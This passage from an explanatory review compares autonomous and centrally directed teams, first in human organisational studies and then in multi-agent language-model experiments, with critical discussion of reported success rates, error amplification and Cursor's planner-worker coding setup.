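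Haas measured autonomy by asking team members to rate, on a five-point scale, how much influence the team had over each of 20 decisions compared with managers, the client country and other outsiders. The decisions ranged from managing site visits and setting quality standards to selecting members, fixing the budget and setting the project's scope. The answers therefore describe what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, whatever the official rules were. Haas also asked how much relevant knowledge members had gathered from four sources outside the team, two within the agency (its local office and its other offices) and two beyond it (the client country and the international development community).

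Taken alone, more autonomy went with higher strategic ratings but had no clear relation to operational ones. The pattern changed once Haas took outside knowledge into account. She used a statistical model that estimates the odds of a higher rating. If *K* is the team's use of outside knowledge, measured in standard deviations from the average, her estimates imply that one standard deviation more autonomy multiplies those odds by

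exp(0.80 + 0.77*K*) for the strategic rating, and

exp(−0.24 + 1.00*K*) for the operational rating.

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. For autonomy, it was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The table gives results for teams whose use of outside knowledge was one standard deviation below average, average, and one standard deviation above average.

| Team's use of outside knowledge | Odds of a higher strategic rating | Odds of a higher operational rating |
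|---|---|---|
| Low (*K* = −1) | × 1.0 | × 0.3 |
| Average (*K* = 0) | × 2.2 | × 0.8 |
| High (*K* = 1) | × 4.8 | × 2.1 |

For a team with an even chance of getting the top operational rating, the chance with one standard deviation more autonomy is about 68% if the team uses a lot of outside knowledge and about 22% if it uses little. These figures are rough, because 96 teams are not many for a model with this many variables. The interaction of 1.00 in the operational formula has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6.

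In Haas's study, the ratings of two teams could differ by at most two points. Teams with high autonomy that used much outside knowledge scored 0.42 points higher on strategic effectiveness and 0.38 points higher on operational effectiveness than teams with high autonomy that used little outside knowledge. They scored 0.74 and 0.32 points higher, respectively, than teams that used much outside knowledge but had low autonomy.

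Her explanation is that autonomy and outside knowledge each protect the team from a danger the other creates. A team that can decide without asking anyone may become isolated. Under time pressure, its members may see consultation as a waste, or they may reject ideas because they come from elsewhere. The team then overlooks better options or spends weeks on a problem another office has already solved. Outside knowledge reduces this danger, but the people who supply it may try to influence the team to serve their own agendas. For example, a ministry that provides the only reliable figures on local roads may also push for a particular road. A team with more authority can use the figures and ignore the pressure.

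Haas did not observe isolation or pressure directly, but some of her other results fit the explanation. Knowledge about the client country was scarcer at the agency than technical knowledge, so the people who supplied it had more power over the teams. Teams benefited from combining autonomy with knowledge from outside the team when that knowledge was about the country, but not when it was technical. The benefit was also clear for knowledge from outside the agency, where agendas were more likely to differ, but not for knowledge from within it.

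The results for different kinds of task are less firm. Haas tested each condition by splitting an already small sample in half, which left 37 to 48 teams in each group. Combining autonomy with outside knowledge helped strategic effectiveness more when the task was complex or the client country was large. It helped operational effectiveness more when the task was new to the team or the deadline was short. None of the four conditions made a significant difference to both ratings.

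Nobody assigned autonomy at random, so a hidden cause could still explain the main result. The most likely one is that expert teams received more autonomy, gathered more knowledge and did better work, but Haas found only low correlations between members' expertise and either autonomy or outside knowledge. Members might also have claimed more influence after hearing that their project had done well, but she found no significant differences between the 19 teams whose members had all answered the survey before the evaluation was complete and the 37 whose members had all answered at least a week afterwards. The teams' autonomy scores are also noisy measures of how much authority each team really had, because only about 5% of the variation in members' answers was between teams and the rest was within them.

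### When members stop checking one another

Autonomy can also change how closely team members watch each other's work. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Langfred, 2004) studied 71 self-managing teams of business students. Members of high-trust teams monitored one another less. This hurt team performance most when members also had high individual autonomy, meaning freedom to decide about their own part of the work.

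Trust and individual freedom can each be harmless in a team but cause trouble when combined. Suppose five students are preparing a business plan, and one of them builds the cost forecast. If the group works through the forecast together, the others may notice a missing expense even if they trust that student completely. If the student works alone, someone else has to decide to check the forecast, and people are less likely to do that when they trust a colleague.

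Too little trust can also harm self-managing teams. In *The downside of self-management*, Langfred (2007) proposes that these teams may respond to conflict by restructuring themselves inefficiently. His longitudinal study examines how conflict affects trust, individual autonomy and task interdependence. For example, two members who have quarrelled might divide a shared task so that they no longer have to talk to each other. That could reduce friction but make the two halves harder to fit together. A supervisor could refuse this arrangement in a manager-led team, but a self-managing team has the right to adopt it and may do so without intending to make its structure worse.

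Team members may also use their authority to divide rewards badly. Smith School of Business describes a study of a chain of beauty shops that let its self-managing teams split the commission on prepaid gift cards. The largest commissions did not go to the best salespeople, even though the workers presumably knew best who had made each sale. Women made up nearly half of the workforce and were more productive than their male colleagues, but earned 24% less. The case is more about fairness than output, but people who aren't rewarded for their sales have less reason to make them.

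The beauty shops also show the problem Fama and Jensen warn about, since the people who proposed the split also approved it and gained from it. The workers knew more about who had made each sale, which was a good reason to ask them but a weaker reason to let them settle the payments without review.

### When members approach the task differently

Anne Nederveen Pieterse, John Hollenbeck and colleagues compared self-managing teams with teams that had a formal leader. According to Smith School of Business, where one of the researchers works, they observed 57 teams of five US university students working on a changing computer simulation. They focused on goal orientation, which is how a person approaches the goals of a task. Some people mainly want to learn, so they seek feedback and take time to understand the task, while others mainly want to show that they are competent and prefer tasks where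 others can see them succeed.

Self-management helped only teams whose members had the same orientation. Those members tended to approach the task in similar ways, shared information and agreed easily on what to do. In teams with mixed orientations, members shared information less well, and self-management did more harm than good. A leader made it easier for those teams to coordinate and focus on the same target.

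All five students had the same assignment, so their disagreement differed from the conflict of interest in Dessein's model. A student who wants to understand the simulation may think it is too early to act, while a teammate who wants a good score thinks it is time. Without a leader to settle the disagreement, the team may argue for longer or never resolve it.

The study gives managers limited practical help. Matthias Spitzmuller, one of the researchers, says that people overestimate how much they care about learning, so surveys can mislead and past behaviour is the best guide. He also asks whether more diverse organisations generally need more hierarchy, but the experiment can't answer that because it tested differences in goal orientation among students, not differences in nationality, profession or experience. Teams that work together for years may also learn to manage differences that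 disrupt teams in a short simulation.

### When several teams depend on one another

Large tasks often need a multiteam system, meaning several teams with their own jobs but a shared larger goal. After a road accident, for example, firefighters free the injured, an ambulance crew takes them to hospital and surgeons operate. A decision that suits one team may create problems for the next.

Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, found that linked teams performed worse overall when they did their own planning. Decentralized planning led the teams to show more initiative and aim higher, which helped performance, but it also led them to take excessive risks and coordinate badly, which hurt it more. By contrast, earlier research on small stand-alone teams had found mostly benefits from decentralization.

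The same behaviour may cause both the gains and the losses. A team that makes its own plan has more reason to commit to it and set an ambitious goal. But the plan may rely on help that another team has already promised elsewhere, and an ambitious plan usually leaves less spare time or equipment to cope without that help. If two rescue teams each plan to use the only helicopter at noon, their plans conflict even if each is sensible on its own.

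In *Teamwork in Multiteam Systems*, Marks, DeChurch and colleagues ran a simulation of a multiteam system over several rounds that required different levels of interdependence. How teams worked with one another predicted the performance of the whole system, even after accounting for how members worked within each team. A company could therefore have several excellent self-managing teams and still perform poorly overall.

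The usual remedy is a central leadership team that oversees the others. Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) note in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* that most research on multiteam systems assumes this remedy is right. They accept that there is evidence for it but argue that hierarchy both helps and impedes these systems. The results on decentralized planning are consistent with this, since a central planner that stops two teams from claiming the same helicopter may also remove the initiative they showed when they planned for themselves.

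### Which decisions, and how many of them

Most of these studies treat autonomy as a single quantity. Haas, for instance, averaged each team's influence across all 20 decisions, so a team that controlled its budget but not its membership could have the same score as a team with the opposite rights. This makes it hard to tell which decision right produced the benefit.

Boss and colleagues separated the right to choose teammates from the right to choose a business idea in a field experiment, *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, published in *Organization Science*. They randomly assigned 939 students on an entrepreneurship course to have one right, the other, both, or neither. They then measured the quality of the teams' pitch decks, the slides founders show to investors.

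In an experiment by Boss and colleagues, student teams that could choose either their members or their idea did better than teams that could choose neither, and choosing the idea helped more. Students who choose an idea can pick one that suits their interests, and those who choose their teammates can work with people they already know. But the gain disappeared in teams that chose both. The researchers suggest that these teams may have become overconfident and complacent, though the experiment provides weaker evidence for this explanation than for the loss of the gain.

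The students' results suggest that a decision right that helps a team on its own can have no benefit, or even do harm, when the team already holds another. If so, a company would be wrong to infer from Hackman's ladder that each step up improves performance.

Janz, Colquitt and Noe (1997), in *Knowledge worker team effectiveness*, also distinguished between autonomy over planning, over the product and over people. They found that the three kinds combined differently with another condition of the team's work. They also found that good working habits, such as helping and sharing, contributed more to effectiveness when teams had high-quality goals and passed on information efficiently, and less when teams were under time pressure. Autonomy that improves how members treat one another may therefore do little to improve results if the team lacks a clear goal.

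There may also be a best amount of autonomy. *Daily team communication, manager role clarity and experienced autonomy in distributed teams* (2026) reports two studies of teams whose members work in different places. In both, the effect of autonomy was curved, with a middle level better than a low or high one. One study measured the manager's effectiveness, and the curve depended on how clear managers were about their own role. The other measured coordination within the team, and the curve depended on how members communicated each day. The best level therefore varies, so a company can't simply copy it from elsewhere.

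Haas looked for a similar downturn at high levels of autonomy and did not find one. Both results can be right, because her teams' average scores ran only from 2.75 to 4.32 on the five-point scale, so none of them made almost every decision or almost none. She also measured outcomes by experts' ratings of the finished project, and a team can produce a good report even if it coordinated poorly along the way.

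### Why interdependence matters in some studies but not in others

Ryu and colleagues found that team autonomy was equally useful whether or not members depended heavily on one another. Langfred's and Lanaj's results seem to suggest otherwise, because members who work unchecked and teams that plan separately should do the most damage when others rely on their work. Part of the disagreement arises because "autonomy" refers to a different arrangement in each of the three cases.

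Hospital managers can give up control of staff rotas in different ways. If the nurses on a ward draw up their rota together, they have team autonomy. If each nurse picks their own hours, they have individual autonomy, and some nights may have no cover. If every ward and operating theatre draws up its own rota, the hospital has decentralized planning across teams, and surgeons may finish an operation when the recovery ward has no free staff.

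Ryu and colleagues measured the effect of giving authority to the team as a whole. Members of such a team can still adjust to one another, and the more they depend on one another, the more they gain from doing so. Langfred's 2004 study examined freedom for each member, which can prevent that adjustment unless members keep checking each other's work. Lanaj and colleagues examined planning by separate teams, where a decision may affect people outside the team that makes it. Interdependence may make no difference to the benefit of team autonomy but make individual freedom and planning by separate teams more dangerous.

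Opposite effects may also cancel out. Interdependence makes it more valuable for a team to settle problems quickly among its members, but it also lets one member's mistake spread further. Haas cites other work by Langfred in which self-managing teams suffer from too little interdependence, the reverse of the danger in the hospital example. If interdependence helps some teams and hurts others, a meta-analysis could find no average difference even though interdependence matters a great deal in particular teams. Janz and colleagues found variation across kinds of autonomy, which makes this more plausible because an average over all kinds would hide that variation.

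A third possibility is that the studies in the meta-analysis differed too little in interdependence. People who hardly depend on one another rarely count as a team, so the meta-analysis may have compared moderate with high interdependence. A meta-analysis that compares studies' averages can also miss the effect of a condition that varies mainly within each study.

The difference between the three arrangements is probably the most important of these explanations, because it follows from what the researchers studied and does not require any of them to be wrong. To test it directly, an experiment could give the same decisions to individual members, a whole team or several linked teams, and vary how much their tasks depend on one another. None of the studies described here did all of this.

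### Conditions and strength of evidence

The table sorts the evidence by study design. In an experiment, researchers assign people or teams to different conditions. A field study follows a real organisation through a change or examines the results afterwards. A correlational study compares teams that already differ, so it is the weakest basis for predicting what would happen if a manager gave a team more authority.

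| Condition | Effect of more autonomy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average across many kinds of team | Better functioning, performance and attitudes | Mainly correlation: 69 studies (Ryu and colleagues) |
| Work is uncertain, not routine | Larger gain in performance | Field study (Cordery and colleagues); mainly correlation (Ryu and colleagues) |
| A monitor delays approvals | Larger fall in prices; 9% on average across monitors | Experiment with individual officers (Bandiera and colleagues) |
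| Team uses much outside knowledge | Higher strategic and operational ratings | Correlation: 96 teams (Haas) |
| Team uses little outside knowledge | No strategic gain; lower operational rating | Correlation: same 96 teams (Haas) |
| High trust and high individual autonomy | Less monitoring and worse performance | Correlation: 71 student teams (Langfred, 2004) |
| Conflict in a team that can restructure itself | Possible move to a less efficient structure | Correlation over time (Langfred, 2007) |
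| Members divide a reward among themselves | Best sellers do not get the largest share | Field study of one company (Smith School of Business) |
| Members share a goal orientation | Self-management pays off | Laboratory comparison: 57 student teams (Smith School of Business) |
| Members differ in goal orientation | Self-management does worse than a formal leader | Same laboratory comparison |
| Linked teams plan separately | More initiative, but greater losses from risk-taking and poor coordination | One study of multiteam systems (Lanaj and colleagues) |
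| Team may choose its members or its idea | Better pitch decks | Experiment: 939 students (Boss and colleagues) |
| Team may choose both | Gain disappears | Same experiment |
| Very low or very high autonomy | Less effective managers and worse coordination | Two studies of distributed teams, probably correlation; Haas found no downturn in project ratings |
| High interdependence within one team | No change in the average benefit of team autonomy | Mainly correlation (Ryu and colleagues) |

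## Do AI teams perform better under central direction or when members decide for themselves?

Researchers can compare AI teams with and without a leader by starting the same language model afresh under each arrangement and counting how many tasks it completes. They can't easily do this with a human team, because its members learn from the first attempt. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams, all with the same tools and instructions. Anthropic withdrew one model before the researchers could run it on two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

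| Task set | Kind of work | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 28% | 32% |
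| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The percentages are average success rates. Averaged over the six sets, the single agent and the decentralized teams both reach about 46%, and the centralized teams about 44%. Centralized and decentralized teams differ by at most about five points on any set, while a team and a single agent can differ by almost thirty. For these tasks, the choice between a team and a single agent mattered much more than whether the team was centralized.

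Kim and colleagues report relative changes, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. The centralized teams' gain on financial research, from 35% to 63%, is a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, the relative loss ranges from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. The decentralized teams' relative gain on web search is 9.2%, or about three percentage points.

Financial research suits a team because members can study revenue, costs and market conditions separately. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. Every member also sees the same inventory, so Jensen and Meckling's argument for moving decisions to whoever has the knowledge doesn't apply.

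### Did the teams have more computing power?

Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, but other figures in their paper suggest that they did not fully succeed. The single agent took about 7 turns per task, decentralized teams 26, centralized teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. The settings also limited a single agent to 10 steps, while three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total.

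They also report that centralized teams achieved about a third as many successes per token as the single agent. Since the two had nearly the same average success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra computing. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to attribute to a difference in computing, because the teams did worse despite taking more turns.

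### Which agent should be the strongest?

A centralized team may benefit more from strong workers than from a strong orchestrator. Kim and colleagues tested this on web search by pairing a strong and a weak model from the same company. With OpenAI's models, a strong orchestrator with weak workers solved 19% of the tasks, and a weak orchestrator with strong workers solved 21%. The figures were 37% and 42% for Anthropic's models, and 18% and 23% for Google's. The differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, but strong workers did better with all three companies' models. The workers did the searching, so an orchestrator could hardly make up for pages they failed to find.

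Centralized teams that mixed stronger and weaker models still did worse than teams using only the stronger model. Mixing hurt decentralized teams less, and five of the six decentralized teams that mixed models from one company slightly outperformed the version using only the stronger model. Other experiments, on perimeter defence and self-organizing teams, test more directly how the agents' ability affects the value of wider authority.

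### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents begins to reduce performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Suppose one coder in the billing team can repair 80 of 100 faults alone. A team can then add at most 20 repairs, but it has to coordinate on all 100. If the coder can repair only 20, the team could add up to 80 with the same coordination.

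The figure of 45% is much less certain than the reasoning. It comes from dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first could plausibly be positive, negative or zero. The second measures how much the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent improves. It was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) once Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same task set. They call this shrinking benefit their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite for it shows only that all arrangements score higher on tasks where a single agent does better.

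Some of the averages don't fit the 45% threshold. On Workbench a single agent solved 63% of tasks, yet decentralized teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench it solved only 34%, yet centralized teams did worse. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and task set from the two software benchmarks, but each combination used just 20 tasks. With so few tasks, luck could lift a single agent's score above both the threshold and its team's score, making the threshold appear to fit. An engineer can reasonably treat a high single-agent score as a warning against adding agents, but not 45% as a cut-off.

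### What an R² of 0.373 means

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to their results. It predicts a success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. To test it, they divided the 260 results into five parts, fitted the equation to four and used it to predict the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every part.

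The resulting R² was 0.373. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Suppose guessing the average is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. With an R² of 0.373, the typical error falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.373), or about 16 points, which is still too large for a company to know what success rate to expect.

An equation that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. Each measure also has only one value per arrangement. For example, every centralized team has an overhead of 285%, whatever its task. An equation that includes these measures therefore can't separate the effect of overhead from the effects of other features of centralized teams.

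The equation is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting scores. It identified the best of five arrangements in 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six task sets, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar set remains difficult.

The equation predicted poorly for three newer models, even on web search, a familiar set of tasks. It predicted that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash would each do best in a hybrid team and solve 56% of the tasks. The hybrid teams solved between 39% and 44%, and for each model a centralized or decentralized team did better. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best in a decentralized team (50%, against 44% in a centralized one), while Gemini 3.0 Flash did best in a centralized team (48%, against 40% in a decentralized one), even though both models come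 from the same company and have the same score for general ability. Anyone choosing between the two arrangements would do better to try both on their own tasks than to rely on the equation.

### How errors spread through a team

One argument for central direction is that an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a report, each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the report. If nobody checks the parts, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of reports will be faulty.

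If a checker catches 80% of the wrong parts and gets them repaired, each part has only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the share of faulty reports falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If it catches 40%, the share is 26%. The calculation also assumes the checker never spoils a correct part and can make the other agents revise their work.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make one. But agents that run on the same model may all misread the same instruction. In the extreme case, all ten fail on the same 5% of reports. Fewer reports are then faulty than if the errors were independent, but each faulty one is wrong throughout. It is more dangerous for an agent and its checker to share a misunderstanding. A checker that normally catches 80% of mistakes may catch none of those caused by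 an instruction it has also misread.

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. These numbers are estimates, based on the length of the agents' records, of how much extra work arises when coordination fails. That is an odd thing to measure in independent teams, whose members don't coordinate. The numbers don't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails on about half of the tasks. The corresponding ratio for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

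Error rates by type are easier to interpret. Agents lost track of facts they needed at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. For contradictions, the rates were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. Checking by an orchestrator thus worked somewhat better than checking by peers, and both worked better than no checking. Hybrid teams had the highest rate of coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

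The orchestrator in these experiments both plans and checks the work, so the results don't show whether planning or checking reduced the errors. Fama and Jensen treat them as separate steps of a decision, and a company can separate them too. For example, the billing team's coders could divide the repairs among themselves while the tester still checked every one.

### Settings between central and local control

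Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, compared central control, local control and a range of mixtures of the two. They used the same five agents throughout, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B. An index *d* between 0 and 1 set how much the agents could decide.

At *d* = 0, the whole task goes to a centralized team. Its controller makes a plan, picks a worker for each step and reviews the result, and it can order a step to be redone. At *d* = 1, the whole task goes to a decentralized team, in which whichever agent has the task may do it, split it or forward it to another agent. At any setting in between, a coordinator first splits the task and then sends each part to one of the two teams at random. The index controls both the size of the parts and the chance that a part goes to the decentralized team:

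- up to *d* = 0.5, the parts are small and the chance is 2*d*;
- above 0.5, the parts are larger and the chance is 2*d* − 1.

At *d* = 0.25, for example, each team gets about half of the small parts, and at *d* = 0.75 each gets about half of the larger ones. But a higher *d* does not always mean more local control, because the index joins two separate scales at 0.5. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.5001 moves nearly every part from the decentralized team to the centralized one.

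Peng and colleagues tested fifteen values of *d* on five sets of questions. The agents had practised on other questions and kept a record of what they learned. One set, MMLU-Pro, appears twice in the table because the agents took it once after practising on BBH puzzles and once after practising on MMLU-Pro questions. The percentages are the average share of correct answers over two or three runs.

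| Questions | Whole task, centralized (*d* = 0) | Small parts, nearly all centralized (*d* = 0.0001) | Small parts, all decentralized (*d* = 0.5) | Whole task, decentralized (*d* = 1) | Best setting between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
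| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| SMFR (share-trading calculations) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

In five of the six cases, at least one of the thirteen intermediate settings beat both ends of the range. The best of thirteen will often look good by luck, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. On AIME, and on MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH, the median intermediate setting did slightly worse than the better end. The other three of the five cases are more convincing because 38 of their 39 intermediate results were above both ends.

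The effect of decentralization can depend heavily on the task. On BBH, the exception, complete decentralization raised the score from 21.7% to 95.3%, while on SMFR it reduced the score from 24.3% to 4.2%. The agents had practised on BBH puzzles, which may have helped the decentralized team. But they had also practised on MMLU-Pro, where complete decentralization wasn't the best choice and its two runs scored about 46% and 82%.

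### Splitting the task or sharing authority?

Unlike the two extremes, the intermediate settings split the task and divide the parts between the two teams. At *d* = 0.0001, a part has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going to the decentralized team, so control is almost as central as at *d* = 0, and the main difference is that the coordinator splits the task first. Splitting the task alone raised the score in five of the six cases in the table, by between 7.5 and 53.3 points.

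Sending all the small parts to the decentralized team instead had a smaller effect in most cases. It added 13.3 points on BBH, 6.5 on RBench-T and 3.2 on MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH. It did not change the other MMLU-Pro result, and it lowered scores on AIME and SMFR. Much of the apparent benefit of shared authority may therefore come from splitting the task.

Peng and colleagues make a similar point, but caution that they cannot isolate the effect of splitting the task because the way the team carries out the work and assembles the answer also changes. On BBH, for example, the undivided centralized team scored 21.7%, which is very low for a model that reaches 75% once the coordinator has split the task. The undivided team may have had a mechanical problem, such as giving answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. This can't be checked from the records that Peng and colleagues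 kept for their analysis, because they don't include the answers.

Even in the "decentralized" setting at *d* = 0.5, the coordinator still makes an important decision by choosing the parts of the task. The agents decide only how to handle the parts they receive, much like Hackman's self-managing teams, so this setting doesn't test whether agents can plan a large task together.

In all six cases, scores also varied more between runs when the parts were large than when they were small. The variance was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high, and a ratio of 4.0 means that the typical deviation doubled. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger part leaves more choices to the agent that receives it, so a small difference early on can lead to a different answer. The exact ratios are unreliable because there were only two or three runs per setting. Still, a company that needs the same invoice calculated the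 same way every time has some reason to delegate in small parts.

### When central direction adds little

The trading questions in SMFR come from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers also worked on the experiments with *d*. The paper tests six systems in which software designs the team by choosing the agents' roles, who receives which information and how to combine the results. It focuses on centralized systems, so its findings provide little evidence about decentralized teams.

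They compared these systems with a much simpler method, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is used. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and the cost of each complete test.

| Test | Five answers and a vote | Best of the six automatic systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
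| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |
| SMFR (share trading) | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 |

The automatic systems won on two of the five tests, at nearly twice the cost on one and eleven times the cost on the other. This comparison favours them, because it uses the best of six systems, picked after the results were known. The claim by Jwalapuram and colleagues that such systems consistently underperform is still slightly too strong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, an automatic system called DyLAN scored 87.3% on science questions, against 83.1% for the vote, and cost less.

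In practice, the systems showed little real division of labour. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Of 14 workflows that AFlow designed, seven simply ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. MAS-Zero's verifier tended to choose one of the earliest answers, so the later agents cost money but rarely affected the result.

In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, independent teams usually did worst, but the aggregator joined their members' outputs without comparing them. Collecting five separate answers to one question is much like using an independent team, and with a vote at the end it is hard to beat. The independent teams may therefore have done poorly as much because their outputs weren't compared as because they had no leader.

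Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a centralized team by hand for SMFR. Each question gives share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could reach a profit target first (or last). One agent identifies the investors and the target. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the arithmetic, seeing only the figures it needs. An ordinary program assigns the work and compares the investors at the end. With GPT-5, this team answered 96.5% of the questions correctly at a cost of $555, compared with 57.0% and $478 for the vote.

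Central direction can therefore work very well when someone who understands the task divides the work. This test favored the team, though, because the team's builders also designed the questions to suit a team, and the program made the final comparison for the agents. The agents also had to be good enough at their own steps. With the older model GPT-4o, the hand-built team scored 22.6%, almost the same as the 22.1% from voting, because its agents kept making mistakes in finding and calculating figures.

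### Equal status in a large software project

Most of these tests involve a handful of agents and a task that takes minutes. In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, described running agents on software projects for weeks. At first, all the agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its progress. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

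Agents held locks on a shared file for too long or forgot to release them. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of Cursor's account, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was less fragile, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for a whole problem.

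Lanaj and colleagues had found almost the opposite in linked teams of people, which took excessive risks when they planned for themselves. Both groups coordinated poorly, but the human teams would need a leader to restrain them, whereas Cursor's agents needed someone to assign them the hard work.

Cursor replaced equal status among its agents with a hierarchy. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Hundreds of agents worked at once on a single project and wrote more than a million lines of code. A hierarchy can make so many agents manageable if each worker deals only with its planner. Kim and colleagues estimate from their much smaller teams that ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent about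 seven.

Cursor's account is weaker evidence than the experiments. It comes from a company describing its own product, and a million lines of code doesn't show that the program works well. Cursor also introduced planners, specialised workers and a judge, any of which could explain the improvement. The failure of the shared file is more informative because it shows a specific way that giving agents equal status can fail. The agents could choose their own tasks, but none was required to take the hard ones or authorised to release a forgotten lock.

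## How capable must AI agents be before wider authority helps?

Wider authority lets an AI agent act on its bad judgements as well as its good ones. In the earlier example, the engineer should keep the decision if the tester is typically wrong by three hours, even if the tester is unbiased. A stronger model should make smaller errors, so it might safely hold decision rights that a weaker model should not. Testing this requires varying the model and the agents' authority separately.

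Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, came close to doing so. They simulated four defenders guarding a region against two or four intruders. Each defender can chase an intruder, guard one of four fixed stations, or scout for intruders elsewhere. A language model chooses each defender's task once a second, and ordinary control software steers the defender. Each defender sees only a wedge of ground in front of it. A defender that catches an intruder destroys it but is out of action for the rest of the episode. A breach occurs if any intruder enters the region within 40 seconds.

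### Three ways to share out the defenders

In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to every defender. In the auction team, each defender bids for the tasks it could do, and a fixed procedure gives each task to the highest bidder. In the independent team, each defender takes the task it rates highest, whatever the others are doing.

Ullah and colleagues first ran all three teams on a low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Intruders breached the region in 32% of episodes against the commander team, 29% against the independent team and 15% against the auction team. Each figure covers 240 episodes under four network conditions, three of which involved lost messages or a short radio range. Nearly all of the auction team's advantage came from episodes with four intruders, where the breach rate was 53% for the commander team, 54% for the independent team and 23% for the auction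 team.

The independent defenders often chased the same intruder. Ullah and colleagues checked the defenders' tasks once a second, and on a perfect network at least two independent defenders had the same task in 68% of the checks. This never happened in the auction team. The commander also avoided duplicates, but it almost never sent anyone to scout. In the commander's team, a given intruder was out of every defender's sight 59% of the time, compared with 41% in the auction team. The commander also depended on its orders arriving. When the radio range was short, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task got through, and the team's breach rate rose by 18 percentage points.

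The auction's success shows that a decentralized team can do well if it has a reliable way to share out tasks, which Cursor's equal-status agents lacked. But the auction is a program, so its success doesn't show that language models can settle conflicts by talking.

### Choosing from a menu or setting the weights

The auction team's language models influence the choice of tasks indirectly, by adjusting the scores that a formula gives each task. Ullah and colleagues varied how much of the formula a model could change, which they call its authority.

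At low authority, the model chooses one of four preset weightings, such as "aggressive" or "scouting". It also marks each intruder as low, medium or high priority and names up to three preferred tasks. At high authority, it sets all 12 weights in the formula itself and gives each intruder a multiplier between 0 and 2. The value of pursuing an intruder, before subtracting costs such as travel, is

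*m*(*t* + *gpu*).

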